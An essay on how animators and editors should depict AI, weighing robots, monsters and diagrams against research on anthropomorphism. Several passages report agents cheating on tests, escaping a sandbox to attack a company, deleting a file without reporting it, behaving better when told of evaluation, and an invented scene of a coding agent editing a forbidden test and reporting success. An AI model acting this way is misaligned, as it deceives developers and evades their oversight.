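The experiments suggest that an explainer's message matters more than how human its AI seems. Human-like wording made almost no difference in Hou and colleagues' articles, while alarming articles changed some opinions within an hour. Film villains had little effect without a matching sentence. The companion video did change how people saw language models, but it paired its robot with a message about friendship. On this evidence, drawing an AI with eyes probably won't undo a careful script.

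But most of this evidence concerns words, and pictures may work differently. A reader can pass over "the model thinks" as an ordinary figure of speech, but a character's face stays on the screen even while the narrator talks about something else. Movement is even harder to ignore, as when Heider and Simmel's viewers saw a moving cardboard triangle as a bully. None of the experiments on danger included movement. Küster and colleagues' robot videos did, but they showed real machines and had no script about misaligned AI.

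An hour-long experiment also can't measure the effect of years of viewing. Somebody who sees one red-eyed robot in a survey has already seen hundreds elsewhere, so one more may change nothing even if the earlier ones had a large effect. Children who grow up with cute robots might end up with quite different expectations of AI from children who grow up with monsters.

### An experiment that would settle more of it

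A direct test would use the same script and recorded voiceover about an AI that harms people through indifference, and change only the AI's appearance. Four groups would each see a character that looked human and harmless, human and menacing, alien and harmless, or alien and menacing. A fifth group would hear the same narration over labelled diagrams, and a sixth would watch an unrelated video.

The characters would have to follow the same paths at the same speeds, since movement alone can suggest intent. Each of the four types would also need several designs, because any one robot might be unusually likeable. Before the experiment, other people would rate still pictures of the designs to check that the menacing humans looked as menacing as the menacing aliens.

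Afterwards, everyone would answer separate questions about four things:

- Intent: did the AI in the video want to hurt people, and do real AI systems have aims of their own?
- Danger: how much harm could advanced AI do?
- Plausibility: how likely is something like this to happen, and does AI come up when people list the main threats to humanity unprompted?
- Understanding: why did the AI in the video cause harm?

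The question about understanding is the most revealing. The narrator would have explained that the AI was indifferent, so a viewer who answered that it hated people would have believed the picture over the script. The researchers should repeat all the questions a month later, because an effect that fades within days matters much less.

The experiment would need a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the number required on each side of a comparison is roughly:

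n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The effect of autonomy in Pauketat and colleagues' largest experiment was about 0.11. A study planned to detect an effect of 0.1 needs 1,568 people on each side of a comparison. Two of the four character groups see a human design and two see an alien one, so 784 people in each group would be enough to compare human with alien designs, or harmless with menacing ones. Six groups of 800 would total 4,800 people, which is more than took part in any of the experiments above but manageable for an online survey.

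Menacing designs might raise both perceived danger and plausibility, in which case the usual objection to them would be wrong. They might instead raise perceived danger but lower plausibility, so campaigners who used them to frighten viewers would make their warnings harder to believe. If the diagrams did as well as every character on all four measures, the characters' only use would be to keep people watching. To test whether they do, the researchers would also have to let viewers stop the video whenever they liked and record when they did.

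To test the effects of long exposure, a study would need some participants to watch a new explainer every week for several months, always with the same type of character, while others watched versions with the same scripts but diagrams instead of characters. This would still be brief compared with growing up watching robots in films, but it could show whether an effect too small to notice after one video grows with repeated viewing.

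## Should an AI be drawn as a creature at all?

Some researchers and campaigners want to remove robots and monsters from pictures of AI without waiting for an experiment on viewers. They argue that AI is software that companies build and sell, so drawing it as any creature misrepresents it. Defenders of these drawings reply that AI systems now behave enough like agents to be fairly drawn as agents.

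### The case against

Dihal and Duarte (2023), in *Better Images of AI*, set out the objection most fully. Their guide draws on a year of discussions with more than 100 people from technology, the media, education, research, policy and the arts. It covers stock images, the ready-made pictures that editors use with articles, so it applies to cartoons only by extension. They advise against eight things:

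- the colour blue, which can seem male, clinical and distant
- falling computer code, an echo of the *Matrix* films
- the human brain
- references to science fiction
- white robots
- white men in suits
- anthropomorphism
- versions of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*, in which a human hand touches a robot's

The most important complaint for animators is about responsibility. Dihal and Duarte argue that a human-looking AI seems to act of its own free will, which hides the people who made it. If a cartoon robot turns down a loan application, viewers will probably wonder what is wrong with the robot and be less likely to ask which bank bought the software or who chose the data it learned from.

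They also think these pictures misstate what AI can do. A robot deep in thought, or solving equations on a blackboard, suggests that human-like intelligence is about to arrive. Science fiction also distracts from AI's present effects. Chubb and Çetin, who advised the Better Images of AI project, wrote about the LaMDA story on a London School of Economics blog in 2022. A Google employee had claimed that LaMDA, a language model, was sentient, and much of the press illustrated the story with the Terminator.

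In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem compares illustrating a story about language models with a robot to illustrating a story about apples with a photo of a pear. AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots* sets the rule that an article should show a humanoid robot only if it is explicitly about humanoid robots.

Some theorists go further and treat attributing a mind to an AI as the mistake. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare it to seeing faces in clouds and call it *linguistic pareidolia*. People normally hear fluent, responsive language only from other people, so they sense a mind behind any text that has those qualities. Freire and colleagues claim only that this impression can be much stronger than the evidence, not that every such attribution is wrong.

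Others do make the stronger claim. According to AIhub's *Review of "Exploring metaphors of AI"* (2025), the researcher Rainer Rehak argued that making a decision requires real alternatives, responsibility, intention and an inner model of the world. He thinks AI systems have none of these, and that their answers vary only because of randomness. *AI and World Models* (2026) denies that a language model contains any beliefs, feelings or intelligence.

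### What the critics would draw instead

Dihal and Duarte offer four principles:

- Honesty: show what the system can do, and nothing more. Medical AI shouldn't be a humanoid robot with a stethoscope.
- Humanity: show people making and using AI, including engineers, users and the workers who label training data.
- Necessity: check that the picture needs to show AI at all. An article about AI in farming should rely on pictures of farming as much as on pictures of AI, and preferably blend the two.
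- Specificity: show the particular technology or effect that the story is about.

Humanity and specificity are easy to apply to an explainer. A scene about RLHF, for example, could show the people who rate the answers. Honesty is harder, because a video about future AI has to show systems that don't exist yet. The best an animator can do is make it obvious which scenes show the present and which are speculation.

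The principles don't rule out every creature. AIhub's review, which describes a Better Images of AI workshop, includes an illustration called *Stochastic Parrots at Work*. ("Stochastic parrot" is a critic's name for a language model that strings words together without understanding them.) According to its published description, the illustration shows neon birds in an office with three people, servers and filing cabinets, with one bird writing on a digital mesh and another carrying a paper. It depicts the AI as a flock of birds but also includes the people and the hardware.

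Alternatives can also be hard to find. Mustaklem admires the Better Images of AI library, but none of its pictures suited her work for a healthcare client.

### Do robots really dominate?

Critics often assume that images of AI are full of robots. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) checked this using 818 images from 589 articles about AI in six German national newspapers and news magazines. The study recorded the objects in each image, allowing for more than one.

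| | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, as a share of all pictured objects | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers | 9% | 13% |
| Share of the robots that looked human | 80% | 97% |

The critics' premise is wrong for these publications. The most common subject by far was a person, usually someone the article was about. Robots were becoming rarer and made up only 8% of the objects shown with articles on generative AI in the later period.

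However, only 37% of the objects in 2019 and 23% later were attempts to show the AI itself, rather than something else such as a scientist. If all the robots belong to that group, they made up about 43% of it in 2019 (16 ÷ 37) and 30% later (7 ÷ 23). So robots were uncommon in the papers overall but fairly common among attempts to give AI a visible form, which an animator has to do.

The study covers only the quality press of one country. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues mention an automated analysis of other news sites that found robots to be the most common type of image, but they found its reliability hard to judge. Dihal and Duarte mainly described what image libraries offer, and editors don't have to use the bad pictures.

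Some editors still illustrate stories about software with a robot. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports on AI agents that cheat, and its picture shows an android in front of a chalkboard covered in equations. In August 2026, *Scientific American* ran Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, also about software, with a picture of cybersecurity specialists at rows of computers.

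### The case for a creature

The main argument for drawing an AI as a creature comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He observed that people often predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, an approach he called the *intentional stance*. They work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then expect it to act accordingly. For example, you can predict that a chess program will move its queen out of danger without reading any of its code.

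*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps people predict its behaviour. It also warns that a language model's apparent beliefs change easily with the context. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if describing AI systems as agents is useful, then by Dennett's standard that is good evidence that they are agents. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of philosophical accounts, not only Dennett's, allow *language agents*, programs that use a language model to plan and act, to have beliefs and desires.

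Researchers can test whether the stance predicts well. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test a patient, sometimes stating how bad each kind of error would be.

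If a model has something like a belief, a single number should explain all its answers about one patient. Suppose that number is a 40% chance of disease. The model should test the patient if missing the disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, because the threshold for testing is then 1/3. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to 1/2 and the model shouldn't test.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The results for the most capable models are evidence against the claim that attributing beliefs to a model is only an illusion, at least on Dennett's definition of belief. But the test covered beliefs about yes-or-no facts, and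 a model can estimate the risk of kidney disease consistently without having ambitions.

A second argument is that AI agents increasingly act without anyone's approval. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond the task and concealed something. The list can't show how common this is, because nobody counted the times when agents did what the user intended.

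*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A picture of engineers using a tool would leave out what the agents did.

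The argument for drawing AI as an alien creature is that viewers already think of AI as more human than it is. People who say "I asked shoggoth" use the monster as a reminder that the friendly voice isn't a friend. Research described by AIhub supports the premise. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans in 2023 and 2024, and over a year "computer" and "search engine" gave way to "assistant", "friend" and "teacher". A monster at least works against this impression, which a diagram doesn't, but the study didn't show anyone a monster, so whether one would help is a guess.

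### Tools that act

Critics can accept the intentional stance and still object to drawing an AI as a creature. The stance justifies saying "the agent is trying to pass the tests" if that helps predict what happens next, but not giving the agent a face, a body or feelings, which add nothing to the prediction. Freire and colleagues suggest the term *agentic tool* for a system that pursues goals with some independence but whose objectives and limits come from people. A company that releases such a tool remains responsible for it, however independently it acts.

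Defenders can fairly say that parts of the guide are out of date. Dihal and Duarte write that AI technologies are "highly specialised", but a single model can now write software, draft a contract and prove a theorem. They also quote a journalism professor saying that "the human is always in the loop", but no human was in the loop when the agents attacked Hugging Face. An animator who puts a reassuring engineer in every scene could mislead viewers as badly as one who draws a robot.

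The argument that AI "does not 'think'" because it is a program executing algorithms is also weaker than it looks, since knowing that a chess program executes algorithms doesn't help anyone predict its next move.

Drawing the AI as an alien creature may correct the idea that it is a friend, but it hides the company as much as a cute robot does, and viewers who see a monster may conclude that nobody could have made it differently. The parrots in the office avoid this because people appear in the frame with them.

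### One character, many runs

The best argument against drawing an AI as a creature may be that viewers expect a character to have one settled intention. If a cartoon robot cheats in one scene, they will expect it to cheat in the next, or look for a reason it has reformed.

A single robot labelled "AI" can't represent every model, because models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, according to Faisal, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

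These rates aren't fixed traits either, since how the models rank depends on the tasks. Gray Swan scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 equally, at 4.1%, although the plausible range for Opus 5.5 ran from 1.2% to 7.8%. On a different benchmark, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

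When peralice ran Fable 5.2 repeatedly on the same tempting task, it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. This suggests that the average over scenarios doesn't just reflect a consistent character that always cheats at some tasks and never at others. The figure fell to 7% when peralice added one line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

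The fall to 7% fits the view that the model is a cunning creature that behaves when it knows people are watching. But that view doesn't explain why the model also didn't take the shortcut in two-thirds of the runs without the warning, unless it suspected a test in those too.

An agent's behaviour also depends on what its teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated if the team's shared record was empty, and 94% cheated if they saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it. So the variation isn't pure randomness, as Rehak suggests, because the situation changes behaviour in a predictable direction.

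Some of this looks like character. Agents that had seen a successful cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An animator could fairly show an agent picking up a bad habit during a job. But it would be misleading to present that agent as the model's true character when other copies of the model are doing the same job honestly.

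### One scene, four ways

Suppose a shop charges £4 for delivery, or nothing on orders of £50 or more. Its developer asks a coding agent to write a program that calculates the charge, and tells it not to change the tests. The agent's program wrongly charges £4 on an order of exactly £50, so a test that checks for £0 fails. The agent changes the expected charge in that test to £4, the test passes, and the agent reports that the program works.

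The scene is invented, but MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern agents often tamper with the tests that check their work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which agents can edit the test files, and Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* includes 45 complaints of test tampering among 3,607 unverified reports from users. The developer's instruction is important because, without it, the agent might just have been correcting what it took for a bad test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts behaviour as cheating if a model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid.

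#### A cute robot

A small, round robot frowns at a red cross, rubs out the £0, writes £4 and beams at the green tick. It seems to want to please its owner and not to know any better. Viewers don't see that it had already read the rule, or that a customer will pay £4 too much. The scene also leaves out the company that trained it. Adding the line "The developer had told it to leave the tests alone" to the narration would stop the robot from seeming innocent.

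#### A tentacled mass

If an animator draws a coding model as a masked creature whose tentacle rewrites a test behind the developer's back while the mask smiles, the edit looks like part of a plan to deceive people, perhaps the first step in something worse. The drawing hides the duller explanation that developers often train coding models by rewarding them for passing tests, so training can strengthen any trick that passes. The animator could correct this impression by pulling back to show many copies of the creature at identical desks, some changing the test and others repairing the program. Viewers would then find it hard to see the tampering as one monster's secret purpose.

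#### A rising meter

A bar marked "tests passed" climbs from 9 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. This suggests an agent trying to get the highest number, without malice or affection. Besides the usual problems with goal meters, the bar hides what the agent did, because it would rise the same way if the agent had repaired the program. A second bar, "orders charged correctly", would fix this by staying still while the first one filled.

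#### A sequence of steps

1. An AI company trains a model to write code, partly by rewarding it for passing tests.
2. The shop's developer gives an agent built on that model a task, some tests and a rule against changing them.
3. The agent writes a program, and one test fails.
4. The agent changes the test.
5. The agent reports success, and the developer approves the program without looking at what changed.

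Only this version shows where people could have prevented the problem. The developer could have locked the test file, for instance. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple precautions of this general kind reduced cheating by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

Its weakness is that it implies almost no intention. Viewers could mistake step 4 for a glitch or for something the developer wanted. It also leaves out whatever the agent wrote about its choice. In 72% of the cheating episodes in Thaman's benchmark, the agent gave an explicit rationale, often presenting the trick as a legitimate way to solve the problem. At step 4, the narrator could show that the agent had a choice by saying, "Nobody asked it to change the test, and on another run it might have fixed the program."
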